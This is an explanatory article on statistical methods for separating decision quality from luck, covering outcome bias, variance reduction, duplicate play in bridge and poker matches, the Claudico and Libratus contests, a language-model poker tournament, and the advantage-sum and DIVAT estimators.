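# Luck-adjusted evaluation of agents that act under uncertainty: from computer poker to tool-using language models

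## Why outcomes are a noisy measure of decisions

Luck-adjusted evaluation uses statistical methods to measure how good an agent's decisions are when chance also affects its results. The agent may be a poker player, a poker program or a language model that calls software tools. Researchers in computer poker developed most of the methods, because a poker player's winnings depend heavily on the cards even over tens of thousands of hands. In 2026, researchers are applying some of them to language models.

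Suppose an agent has to export data and can call either of two tools. According to a long, reliable log, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 60%. The tools cost the same, and failures are independent. The agent calls the first tool, which fails. Another agent, which never looked at the log, calls the second tool, which works. Even in this simple case, the better decision had the worse outcome. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built 256 synthetic tasks on this pattern, with success rates of 80–93% for the better tool and 50–70% for the worse one.

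If each of these two agents gets one run (one complete attempt at a task, or one hand in poker), the careful agent, which is the better decision-maker, comes out ahead only 36% of the time. The careless agent comes out ahead 6% of the time, and in the other 58% of comparisons both succeed or both fail.

### Three things an evaluator may want

An evaluator of that failed export may want to measure the outcome, meaning what the run produced, such as chips won or a task solved. The outcome is what matters to the person who needed the data, and the evaluator can observe it instead of estimating it.

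An evaluator choosing which agent to use again needs to know the expected value of the agent's policy. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions; game theorists call it a strategy. Its expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This value is defined for a fixed opponent or environment, and it can change a great deal when the opponent changes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Every policy, even "always rock", has an expected value of zero against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, but "always rock" loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern and plays paper. The benchmark itself tests language models against one poker program that does not adapt to its opponents, so according to the paper it misses mistakes that only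 an adapting opponent would exploit.

Question-and-answer benchmarks have a similar ambiguity. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different error bars, and NIST wants evaluators to state which one they are estimating.

An evaluator may also want to grade a single decision, given what the agent knew when it made it. A poker player who folds what would have been the winning hand has not necessarily made a mistake, since the opponent's cards were hidden. A policy with a high expected value can also contain some poor decisions, so a good average does not show that any particular decision was good. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, raises two objections to grading decisions by their outcomes. The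 outcome depends on how the uncertainty resolved, which the decision-maker does not control, and a score based only on outcomes ignores how the context shaped the decision-maker's beliefs and desires. Helzner thinks the practice is defensible only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker had the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

People still judge decisions by their outcomes, an error psychologists call outcome bias. In the original experiment, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient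 died, although they had all the relevant information the physician had. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They found the bias again, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

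Baron and Hershey argue that judging a decision by its outcome is an error when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. A judge who lacks some of that information can reasonably treat a bad outcome as some evidence of a bad decision.

Language models can make a similar mistake. Nakayashiki had 11 models write a "lesson" from a previous run, then gave the lesson and the full log to a new session of the same model. After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when they had the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. Most of the effect came from tasks whose log did not state that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure might indicate a current fault, so switching tools is less clearly a mistake.

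### Expected value, variance and error bars

Some notation makes the rest easier. Write v for the outcome of a run and z for one complete way the run could go, with probability p(z). The expected value is

E[v] = Σ p(z) · v(z)

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, calling the first tool has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around that average:

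Var(v) = E[(v − E[v])²]

Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the outcome. For the first tool it is 0.3.

An evaluator observes n runs and their mean, v̄, but not E[v] itself. If the runs are independent and come from the same conditions, the mean is an unbiased estimator, so E[v̄] = E[v], though any single evaluation may still be far off. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) give a practical reason to require an unbiased estimator, which is that a player cannot appear to do better by adapting their play to the scoring method.

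The variance of the mean is Var(v)/n. Its square root is the standard error, which evaluators estimate as

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation in the sample. A 95% confidence interval is then v̄ ± 1.96 × SE, and about 95% of the intervals an evaluator constructs this way will contain the true expected value. The square root is the expensive part. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs.

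Noise is hardly a problem when comparing the two tools. After 100 runs with each, the standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.05, and the gap between the tools is 0.30. Noise is a much bigger problem in poker.

### Two poker games

Most of the research concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game whose full rules appear in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Before seeing any cards, one player puts a small blind into the pot and the other puts in a big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three public cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting each time. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that players can bet up to their whole stack of chips. If neither player folds, the one with the better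 five-card hand, made from their two private cards and the five public ones, wins the pot. Because stakes differ between games, players measure win rates in big blinds won per 100 hands, or BB/100. Many papers instead use thousandths of a big blind per hand, 10 of which equal 1 BB/100.

A poker player who has seen only their own two cards cannot tell which of 1,225 possible pairs the opponent holds. Situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. A policy assigns probabilities to actions at each information set, because it cannot depend on cards the player does not see. Good policies in such games generally randomise. If a player bets heavily only with strong cards, the opponent soon learns to fold to every heavy bet, so a good player sometimes bets heavily with weak cards too, unpredictably. This gives an evaluator a second source of luck to account for, since results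 depend on when the player happens to bluff as well as on the cards.

Leduc hold'em is a tiny poker game that researchers use for testing. Its deck has six cards: a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Under the rules in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), each player puts in one chip, receives one private card and bets. The players then see one public card and bet again. A private card that matches the public card's rank wins; otherwise, the higher card wins. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes the game as small enough to compute an equilibrium exactly or approximately. An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching to another policy if the other player's policy stays the same.

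That makes Leduc useful, because a researcher can compare an estimate with the right answer. Burch and colleagues had an equilibrium policy play 100,000 hands against an opponent that called or raised at random. The policy's true expected value was 0.69358 chips per hand. It won an average of 0.71673 chips per hand, with a standard error of about 0.018, so the plain average was still off by 3% after 100,000 hands of a toy game.

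### How many hands it takes

The full game is far noisier. In a million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em that Burch and colleagues simulated, with stacks of 100 big blinds, the standard deviation of a single hand was 25.962 chips. The big blind was 2 chips, so this is about 12.98 big blinds. Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% interval of ±5 BB/100, which is ±0.05 big blinds per hand. The number of hands needed is

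n = (1.96 × 12.98 / 0.05)² ≈ 259,000

Even after 259,000 hands, the margin of error of ±5 BB/100 is as large as a strong professional's advantage. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, put the win rates of strong professionals at around 5 BB/100, and Moravčík and colleagues cite the same figure as the least a professional should aim for. For a player with exactly that win rate, the interval would include zero about half the time. Over 10,000 hands, the same player would finish with a net loss roughly 35% of the time.

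In a 2015 match, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by just over 9 BB/100, which professionals consider a huge margin. Burch and colleagues nevertheless consider the result only borderline statistically significant. If the swings in that match were about as large as in the simulation, the formula gives an interval of ±9.0 BB/100 for 80,000 hands.

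Large samples of hands can be expensive even with language models, which do not need seven days of a professional's time. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for 5,000 hands by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. At that price, 259,000 hands by one model would cost about $99,000.

### The control variate

An evaluator who cannot afford more hands can try to take some of the noise out of each one. The standard device is the control variate: a quantity w that correlates with the outcome and whose average the evaluator already knows. In poker, w could be the strength of the private cards a player receives. Its average follows from the composition of the deck, whoever is playing. The evaluator then replaces each outcome v by

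adjusted value = v − c(w − E[w])

where c is a constant. After a better deal than average the evaluator subtracts something, and after a worse one adds something back. Since w − E[w] averages zero, the adjusted value has the same expected value as v whatever the constant. A poor choice of c costs precision and introduces no bias.

Suppose half of all deals are strong and half are weak, and a player wins an average of 3 big blinds on strong deals and loses an average of 2 on weak ones. The player's true expected value is 0.5 big blinds per hand. In a session of 100 hands, the player gets 60 strong deals and averages about 1.0 big blinds per hand, twice the expected value. Let w be 1 for a strong deal and 0 for a weak one, so that E[w] = 0.5, and let c = 5. The adjustment subtracts 5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.5, which brings the average back to about 0.5.

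Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, set out how to choose c. The variance of the adjusted value is

Var(v) + c² · Var(w) − 2c · Cov(v, w)

Here Cov(v, w), the covariance, is the average of (v − E[v])(w − E[w]), which is positive when high outcomes tend to go with high values of w. The middle term is noise that w brings in, and the last term is noise that it cancels. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

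best c = Cov(v, w) / Var(w)

remaining variance = (1 − corr²) · Var(v)

where corr is the correlation between v and w, the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A constant more than twice as large as the best one leaves the evaluator worse off than with no adjustment at all.

A control variate reduces the number of hands needed by a fraction equal to the square of its correlation with the outcome. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the 259,000 hands of the earlier example only to about 194,000. A correlation of 0.9 reduces them to about 49,000, and a tenfold reduction requires about 0.95. A single number for the strength of the private cards will not correlate that strongly, because much of a hand's luck comes later, with the public cards. Correction terms account for this later luck by making the same kind of subtraction at every card. Duplicate play cancels some of the luck by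 giving both sides the same deals.

The evaluator must know E[w]. The number of chips a player bets in a hand also correlates with the outcome, but its average depends on the player's policy, so an evaluator who does not know the policy cannot use it.

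## Dealing the same cards to both sides

Duplicate play, where both sides play the same deals, only requires the evaluator to control the deck. The evaluator does not need to know any average in advance, or anything about how the players play.

The practice goes back to whist, the ancestor of bridge. Henry Jones, who wrote about whist as "Cavendish", tested it in 1857. He concluded that it removed the luck of holding better cards, which was most of the luck in the game, but that some luck remained because bad play sometimes succeeds.

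Bridge tournaments adopted the idea. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) describes duplicate bridge, in which every North–South partnership plays the same set of deals and meets each East–West partnership in turn. Organizers compare each North–South partnership's score only with those of the other North–South partnerships, which held the same cards against the same opponents.

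Heads-up poker needs only two plays of each deal, with the players exchanging seats and cards for the second. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example in which a human with a pair of aces wins $5,000 from a computer with a pair of kings. In the mirrored hand, the computer has the aces and wins $10,000 from a second human with the kings. Although the human won the first hand, the computer did better on this deal because it won twice as much with the aces.

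The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, scored programs this way. Programs suit duplicate play because an organiser can reset them so that they don't remember a deal when they replay it. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) defines a program's duplicate score as its winnings minus its opponent's winnings in the same seat, averaged over both seats. With two players, this equals the sum of the program's winnings in the two seats, because whatever the program wins in one seat, its opponent loses in the other.

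### The variance of a mirrored pair

Let X and Y be one agent's results on the two plays of a deal, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. The evaluator scores the deal by the average, which has variance

Var((X + Y)/2) = ¼ · (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

The same good cards help the agent in one seat and its opponent in the other, so ρ should be negative. Statisticians call Y an antithetic variate, and *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) classifies duplicate play as one.

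If ρ = −0.6, the variance is 0.2σ², while the average of two independent hands has a variance of 0.5σ². The ratio of the two variances is 1/(1 + ρ), here 2.5, so the earlier example would need about 104,000 hands instead of 259,000. Duplicate play has no advantage over dealing fresh cards if ρ = 0, and is worse if ρ is positive.

A simple model shows what ρ measures. Suppose each result is the sum of a part D, which changes sign when the players exchange cards, and a part E, which is independent from one play to the next. Then

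ρ = −Var(D) / (Var(D) + Var(E))

A correlation of −0.6 means that the part that changes sign accounts for 60% of the variance.

The average is unbiased for any value of ρ, but its standard error depends on ρ. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the standard error from the scores of whole pairs. Treating the two plays as independent hands gives the same average but makes the standard error too large when ρ is negative.

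### The luck that remains

Zinkevich and colleagues point out that duplicate play removes only part of the luck, because chance in poker affects more than the starting position. In hold'em, a fixed deck order gives both plays of a hand the same public cards. But once the players make different choices, those cards arrive in different situations.

Suppose Ann has aces and Ben has kings. Each bets a full stack of 100 big blinds before the first public card, and the fifth public card is a king, which wins the pot for Ben. In the mirrored hand, Ann has the kings, folds to a large bet after three public cards and loses 10 big blinds. Ann loses 110 big blinds over the two plays, mostly because the fifth card affected only the first play.

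The players' own random choices, such as when to bluff, also remain a source of luck, because dealing the same cards doesn't control them. AIVAT, a later method, can correct for these choices when the evaluator knows the policy behind them.

Another limit of duplicate play is that it cannot be used on records of ordinary games, because nobody played those deals twice. A human who has just played a hand will remember it, so a match against humans needs two people, one for each side of the cards, and the result measures their combined performance.

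The number of plays grows quickly with the number of players. A full duplicate of a three-player deal takes six plays, one for each way of assigning the players to the cards, and a six-player deal takes 720. Davidson and colleagues describe a six-player human competition that used only six tables. The organisers still had to pre-shuffle 432 physical decks for 72 hands, and when someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organisers had to discard that hand at all six.

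### How much duplicate play saves

Davidson and colleagues used real matches to measure how much duplicate scoring reduces the number of hands needed. They took 180,000 hands from each match in two events of the 2011 computer poker competition, and 1,000 hands from each of two matches between a pair of professionals and a program. For each match, they compared the standard error of the duplicate score with that of the raw winnings. Dividing the first by the second and squaring the result gives the share of hands an evaluator would still need.

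| Setting | Reduction in standard error | Hands still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player no-limit, programs (21 matches) | 2% to 33%, median 9% | 96% to 45%, median 82% |
| Two professionals against a program (2 matches) | 24% and 25% | 57% and 56% |
| Three-player limit, programs (9 programs) | −40% to 40% | 197% to 37% |

The median for no-limit programs corresponds to a ρ of about −0.18, far from the −0.6 in the example, and would reduce 259,000 hands to about 213,000. The two largest reductions came from matches in which one program was losing 4.6 and 17.8 big blinds per hand, respectively, so a precise estimate was hardly necessary. In the two closest matches, where precision matters more, the standard error fell by 14% and 21%.

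In the three-player game, where bets have fixed sizes, duplicate scoring increased the standard error for five of the nine programs. For those programs, the six results on a deal must have been positively correlated. Davidson and colleagues suggest that averaging over all six seatings may not be the best way to combine the results.

The matches with professionals show a benefit and a drawback of scoring players as a team. In one match, the two humans lost an average of 0.78 big blinds per hand. The raw margin of error was ±0.83, so the range included zero until duplicate scoring narrowed the margin to about ±0.62. But one player had roughly broken even while the other lost 1.6 big blinds per hand. Davidson and colleagues think it unfair that the first player shares the defeat. They may be right, although that player's own margin of error was ±0.96.

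### Claudico and Libratus

Matches between humans and poker programs used mirrored cards from early on. In 2007 the program Polaris played four duplicate matches of 500 hands at limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. It won one, lost two and tied one. In 2008 an improved version played six matches, winning three, losing two and tying one.

Claudico played the first such match at no-limit hold'em, at a casino in Pittsburgh in 2015. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, reports that Doug Polk was paired with Jason Les, and Dong Kim with Bjorn Li. Each player played 20,000 hands against Claudico, while his partner played the same hands in a different room with the player's and Claudico's cards swapped. The match ran from 24 April to 8 May, longer than the seven days that Burch and colleagues give.

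Partners' results cannot be compared with each other. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) reports that Polk finished 213,671 chips ahead of Claudico and Les finished 80,482 behind. Les played the cards that Claudico held against Polk, so any luck in the deal that helped Polk hurt Les, and vice versa. Adding their results cancels that luck, while subtracting one from the other to compare them doubles it. Together, Polk and Les won 3.3 BB/100, and Kim and Li won 15.0.

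The four players together won 732,713 chips, or 9.16 BB/100. According to Ganzfried, this was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If the test was two-sided, the 95% margin of error was therefore between about ±9.2 and ±10.9 BB/100. Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers had built Claudico, called the result a "statistical tie". That was generous, since a gap this large between equal players would arise by luck less than 10% of the time.

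The margin of error was at least as wide as the ±9.0 BB/100 calculated earlier for 80,000 independent hands. But that calculation assumed stacks of 100 big blinds, and the players in this match had 200, which allows larger swings.

In January 2017, professionals played against Libratus, Claudico's successor. They agreed to play 120,000 hands, over more days than in 2015 and at two tables at once, to improve the chance of a significant result. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) describes the same mirroring as in 2015. In each pair of professionals, player A received the cards that the computer received against player B, and vice versa. One member of each pair played on the casino floor, and the other was isolated in a separate room.

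Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (BB/100). *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports a p-value of 0.0002, which corresponds to a margin of error of about ±8 BB/100. The size of the lead helped more than the extra hands did. With the same win rate after 80,000 hands, the margin of error would have been about ±10 BB/100, and the result would still have been clear.

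The p-value assumes that the hands were independent, but they were not. Ignoring the mirroring probably makes it too high. On the other hand, both sides adapted during the match. Libratus computed responses every night to bet sizes its opponents had been using, so it was not playing one fixed policy. Brown and Sandholm include the p-value to give some intuition for the variance, and consider the victory unambiguous regardless.

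### Language models that remember earlier hands

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues report a poker tournament that, as far as they know, was the first test of language models to use duplicate play. Each of the ten models played every other model at heads-up no-limit hold'em, and both players started every hand with 100 big blinds.

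At each decision, a model received a text description of the hand and had up to 60 minutes to act. If it attempted two illegal actions in a row, the software checked on its behalf (passed without betting), or folded if there was a bet to match. Professional players helped write the models' instructions, which were to maximise expected value by playing a game-theoretically optimal policy by default and deviating only to exploit an opponent's tendencies.

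The organisers divided play into episodes of 100 hands to see whether models adapt to an opponent. Within an episode, a model could read the history of all previous hands. The organisers revealed both players' private cards after every hand, even if someone had folded. They shuffled the decks for each episode in advance and had the models play the same 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, or 20,000 hands. The 45 pairs played 900,000 hands in total, 180,000 for each model.

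| Model | BB/100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

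GPT-5.2's first place is secure. Its interval does not overlap with any other, and it won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. The order of o3 and Grok 4 is uncertain, and so is the order of the two Claude models.

These win rates are averages over this particular field and would look quite different without GPT-5 mini, whose losses equal about two-thirds of the six winning models' combined winnings. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's high win rate to large margins against favourable opponents.

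Mirrored hands match less closely when the models remember earlier hands. Both plays of an episode start from the same blank history. Suppose that in the third hand of the first play, a model bluffs and its opponent sees the weak cards afterwards. The opponent may call more often for the remaining 97 hands. In the second play, the other model holds those weak cards and may never bluff with them, so its opponent doesn't get the same reason to call more often. By the eightieth hand, the cards still match, but the models are responding to different histories and may be following quite different policies. In the simple model above, E grows relative to D, and ρ moves towards zero. The comparison is still fair because both sides get the same cards, but it cancels less of the noise.

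Memory also makes the hands within an episode depend on each other. If the results of any two hands in an episode have a correlation of r, the variance of the episode's average is

(σ²/100) · (1 + 99r)

A correlation of just 0.01 nearly doubles it. An evaluator who treated the hands as independent would then report intervals that are too narrow.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore used a block bootstrap. This method draws whole episodes at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then calculates its win rate. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. Because each episode stays whole, the interval reflects any correlation within episodes. To also reflect the benefit of duplicate play, each block has to contain both plays of the same 100 deals, because resampling them separately loses the correlation between them.

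Burch and colleagues' simulation used the same stacks, and at its standard deviation 180,000 independent hands would give a margin of ±6.0 BB/100. Nine of the ten intervals in Game Arena are about that wide or wider, despite the mirrored cards. Correlation within episodes may be one reason. Another is probably that most of these models play many hands and play them aggressively, which makes the pots large. Grok 4, which re-raised 57% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, has a margin of ±12. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which re-raised 6% of the time and folded 44%, has a margin of ±4. Grok 4 would need about nine times as many hands to reach the same margin.

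An evaluator could make mirrored hands comparable again by clearing the models' memory after every hand. Earlier computer poker competitions in effect did this by treating each hand independently. But with the memory cleared, the tournament would no longer measure how well the models adapt to an opponent.

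## Subtracting luck with a value function, 2006 to 2013

An evaluator who cannot replay a deal can still estimate how lucky the cards were by using a value function, which estimates the expected outcome from any point in a run. When a card is dealt, the value rises or falls, and the change is an estimate of the luck in that card.

Suppose a poker hand is worth 1 chip to a player at the start. The first card is good and raises the value to 3. An equally likely bad card would have lowered it to −1, so the average over the two cards is still 1. The player then makes a mistake, which lowers the value to 2.5. The last card decides the hand, and the player wins 6 chips or loses 1 with equal probability.

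| | Good last card | Bad last card |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 1 |
| First card | +2 | +2 |
| Mistake | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Last card | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| Outcome | 6 | −1 |
| Outcome minus the luck of both cards | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two outcomes differ by 7 chips, but both have a luck-adjusted score of 0.5, which is the starting value minus the half-chip mistake.

### The advantage sum

In 2006, Zinkevich and colleagues turned this bookkeeping into a general estimator, which they call the advantage sum. In any run,

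outcome = starting value + changes due to decisions + changes due to chance

This holds for any value function that equals the outcome once the run is over, because the values in between cancel. The evaluator subtracts the part due to chance.

To write this as a formula, let h be everything that has happened up to a chance event, e the event itself, and p(e | h) its probability. The value just before the event is the average of the values that could follow it:

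V̄(h) = Σ p(e | h) · V(h, e)

The correction term for the event is V̄(h) − V(h, e), which is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. Adding up the correction terms for every chance event in the run gives

luck-adjusted score = v + Σ [V̄(h) − V(h, e)]

In the earlier hand, Ann has aces, Ben has kings, each has bet 100 big blinds, and the fifth public card is a king. If only the two remaining kings could have won the hand for Ben, Ann would have won with 42 of the 44 unseen cards. The hand was therefore worth (42 × 100 − 2 × 100)/44 = 90.9 big blinds to Ann before that card, and −100 after it. The correction term is +190.9, which accounts for luck that duplicate play could not cancel.

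The proof that the corrections leave the average unchanged is short. Consider any point h where a chance event is about to happen. Among all the runs that reach h, the average correction is

Σ p(e | h) · [V̄(h) − V(h, e)] = V̄(h) − V̄(h) = 0

The first V̄(h) appears because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second follows from the definition of V̄(h). The players' decisions affect how often a run reaches h, but not the average correction there, which is zero. Each correction averages zero, so their sum does too, and the luck-adjusted score therefore has the same expected value as the outcome.

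The proof does not assume that the values are accurate, and it does not use the players' policies. It requires the evaluator to know the chance law and to fix the value function before seeing the results it will adjust. Suppose that in the two-card example the good last card comes 60% of the time, but the evaluator assumes 50%. The true expected outcome before that card is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.2. The correction term brings every outcome to 2.5, so more runs would not reveal the error.

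The accuracy of the values does affect the variance. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that if the value function gives the true expected outcome under the players' actual policies, no estimator that is unbiased for every pair of policies has a lower variance. They also show that a small error in the values increases the variance only slightly, and that errors matter most at points that runs often reach.

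Some variance remains even with perfect values, because the players' decisions still differ from one run to the next. Players make some choices at random, such as whether to bluff, and a player's score goes up when the opponent makes a mistake.

### Backgammon and blackjack

Backgammon players had been subtracting luck in this way for ten years. They estimate how good a position is with a "rollout", in which they play the position out many times and average the results. *Variance Reduction* (Montgomery, 2000) explains how JellyFish 2.0, released in early 1996, made rollouts much shorter. At every turn, the program evaluates the positions that would follow each of the 36 possible dice rolls. The average of these evaluations is the value before the roll, and the luck is the value after the actual roll minus this average. With the luck subtracted, one game typically gives as much information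 as about 25 ordinary games.

JellyFish's developer, Fredrik Dahl, at first kept the algorithm secret, and many players distrusted it. They ran rollouts because they doubted the program's evaluations, so a correction based on those same evaluations looked circular.

Montgomery answers them with a position simple enough to solve by hand. Blue wins at once by rolling a double, which has a probability of 1/6. Otherwise White rolls, and wins three times out of four. Blue's chances are therefore 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%. With exact luck values, every game has an adjusted score of 37.5, whatever the rolls. Even with rough luck values that Montgomery made up, one adjusted game gives about as much information as eight ordinary ones.

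Montgomery then reverses the exact values, so that Blue's best rolls count as bad luck. A win now scores 162.5 and a loss −37.5. The average is 0.375 × 162.5 − 0.625 × 37.5 = 37.5, which is still correct. But wins and losses are now twice as far apart as in an ordinary rollout, so reaching the same precision takes four times as many games.

The same subtraction can compare players instead of positions. In *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill*, Zare (2000) applied it to a game between JellyFish and a rival program, Snowie, using Snowie's evaluations as the values. JellyFish won, for an outcome of +1. Subtracting its estimated luck of +0.865 leaves a luck-adjusted score of +0.135.

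An evaluator could instead have added up the mistakes that Snowie's analysis found in each side's play. Zare points out that this count is biased, because it treats the moves Snowie ranks best as perfect play and so overrates Snowie. For a single game, Zare still thinks the biased count was probably closer to the truth, because the adjusted score was quite noisy. Averaging over many games reduces the noise but not the bias.

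Zare also describes an easy way to introduce bias by accident. Suppose a program values a position at 0.2 before the roll, at 1 after half of the possible rolls, and at −1 after the other half. Luck measured from 0.2 is either +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2 rather than zero. The evaluator has to measure luck from the average of the values after the roll, which here is 0.

Game software now commonly gives players luck estimates. According to GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis*, the program marks a roll as "very lucky" if its value exceeds the average by more than 0.6, and rates players with the luckiest dice "Cheater :-)".

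In blackjack, an evaluator can remove even more of the luck. Kan (2007), in *Postgame Analysis of Poker Decisions*, calculates that two blackjack players who differ by 0.01 bets per game would need about 53,000 games to show which is better. In 2002, David Wolfe published a method that instead scores each action by its expected value minus that of the action a standard policy would choose. Davidson (2014), in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*, reports that Wolfe's estimates settled 100 to 2,500 times faster than raw winnings. Blackjack suits this method unusually well because the dealer follows a fixed rule and an evaluator can compute the expected value of every action.

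### DIVAT: a baseline for limit hold'em

Poker has no such standard. A backgammon program can pick out a best move because both players see the whole board. In poker, players who mix bluffs and honest bets very differently can do equally well, so there is often no single best action. Also, no poker program in 2006 was strong enough to supply the values.

Researchers at the University of Alberta had tried comparing each decision with what the player would have done with all the cards face up. In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan explain why this worked badly. To meet this standard, a player with the second-best possible hand would have to fold whenever the opponent held the best one and raise otherwise, which nobody can do without seeing the opponent's cards. The comparison also favoured cautious players, who folded doubtful hands early and so faced this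 standard less often.

Billings and Kan's replacement is DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (the D stands for Darse, Billings's first name). They designed it for two-player limit hold'em, where bets are fixed at one "small bet" in the first two rounds and two small bets in the last two. The big blind is one small bet, so winning 0.01 small bets per hand equals 1 BB/100.

In each betting round, DIVAT first rates each player's hand from 0 to 1. The rating depends on the share of possible opposing hands that the player's hand beats, either now or on average after the remaining cards are dealt. It uses only the player's own cards and the public ones, and treats every hand the opponent might hold as equally likely.

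The ratings then determine a baseline betting sequence, the way two straightforward players would bet those hands. Before the last round, a player bets with a rating of at least 0.58, raises with at least 0.825 and re-raises with at least 0.93. If the first player to act has 0.70 and the second has 0.90, the first bets, the second raises and the first calls, so each puts in two bets. If they exchange hands, the first bets and the second calls, so each puts in one.

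A player facing a bet folds if the rating is below a threshold that depends on the size of the bet and the pot. With 8 small bets in the pot and a bet of 2 on the last round, the threshold is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.20. Billings and Kan add 0.075 or 0.10 to the threshold in the two middle rounds. The baseline contains no bluffs or traps.

DIVAT uses hindsight only after setting the baseline. It then calculates, from both players' cards, what the hand is worth to each player after the actual betting and what it would have been worth after the baseline betting. The difference is the player's score for that round.

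Billings and Kan work through a hand in which Alfred has the ace and king of clubs and Betty has the seven and six of hearts.

- **Before the public cards.** Betty raises, Alfred re-raises and Betty calls, so each puts in three bets. The baseline is two. Alfred would win 60.4% of the time if nobody folded, so the extra bet from each player is worth 0.604 × 2 − 1 = 0.207 small bets to Alfred.
- **After three public cards.** The king of spades, five of hearts and three of diamonds give Alfred a pair of kings. Alfred checks, lets Betty bet, then raises. Each puts in two bets instead of one, and with a 76.4% chance of winning, Alfred gains 0.527.
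- **After the fourth.** The ten of clubs does not help Betty, who calls a bet when the baseline is to fold. Only 4 of the 44 unseen cards would win the hand for Betty. The call is worth 0.727 to Alfred.
- **After the fifth.** The four of hearts gives Betty a straight. Alfred bets, Betty raises and Alfred calls. This is exactly the baseline sequence, so neither player gains anything.

Alfred loses 11 small bets but has a DIVAT score of +1.46. The last card reduced the value of Alfred's position by 12.7 small bets, and Alfred lost another 4 in the betting that followed. DIVAT counts neither loss against Alfred, because a straightforward player with the same cards would have lost the same amounts.

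These figures come from a simple version of DIVAT that ignores later betting. A more careful version assumes that both players follow the baseline policy for the rest of the hand and gives Alfred +1.19. Most of the difference comes from the first round, where the re-raise is now worth only 0.03 because Betty can fold cheaply if the public cards are bad and win extra bets if they are good.

The careful version is an advantage sum whose value function is the expected outcome if both players follow the baseline from that point on. Zinkevich and colleagues' proof therefore applies to it, but not to the simple version.

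### What DIVAT leaves out, and what it gains

Billings and Kan's baseline ignores most of the context of a poker decision. A player following it draws no conclusions from the opponent's bets in earlier rounds or from previous hands. If Betty raised with a weak hand so that Alfred would call more often in later hands, her score for this hand would include the cost of the raise but not any later benefit. Billings and Kan argue that the omissions do little harm because the same standard applies to both players, and even a "crooked measuring stick" can compare two lengths. The proof is a better argument because it shows that an inaccurate baseline makes the score noisier but leaves the average correct, even if the inaccuracies affect one player more than the other.

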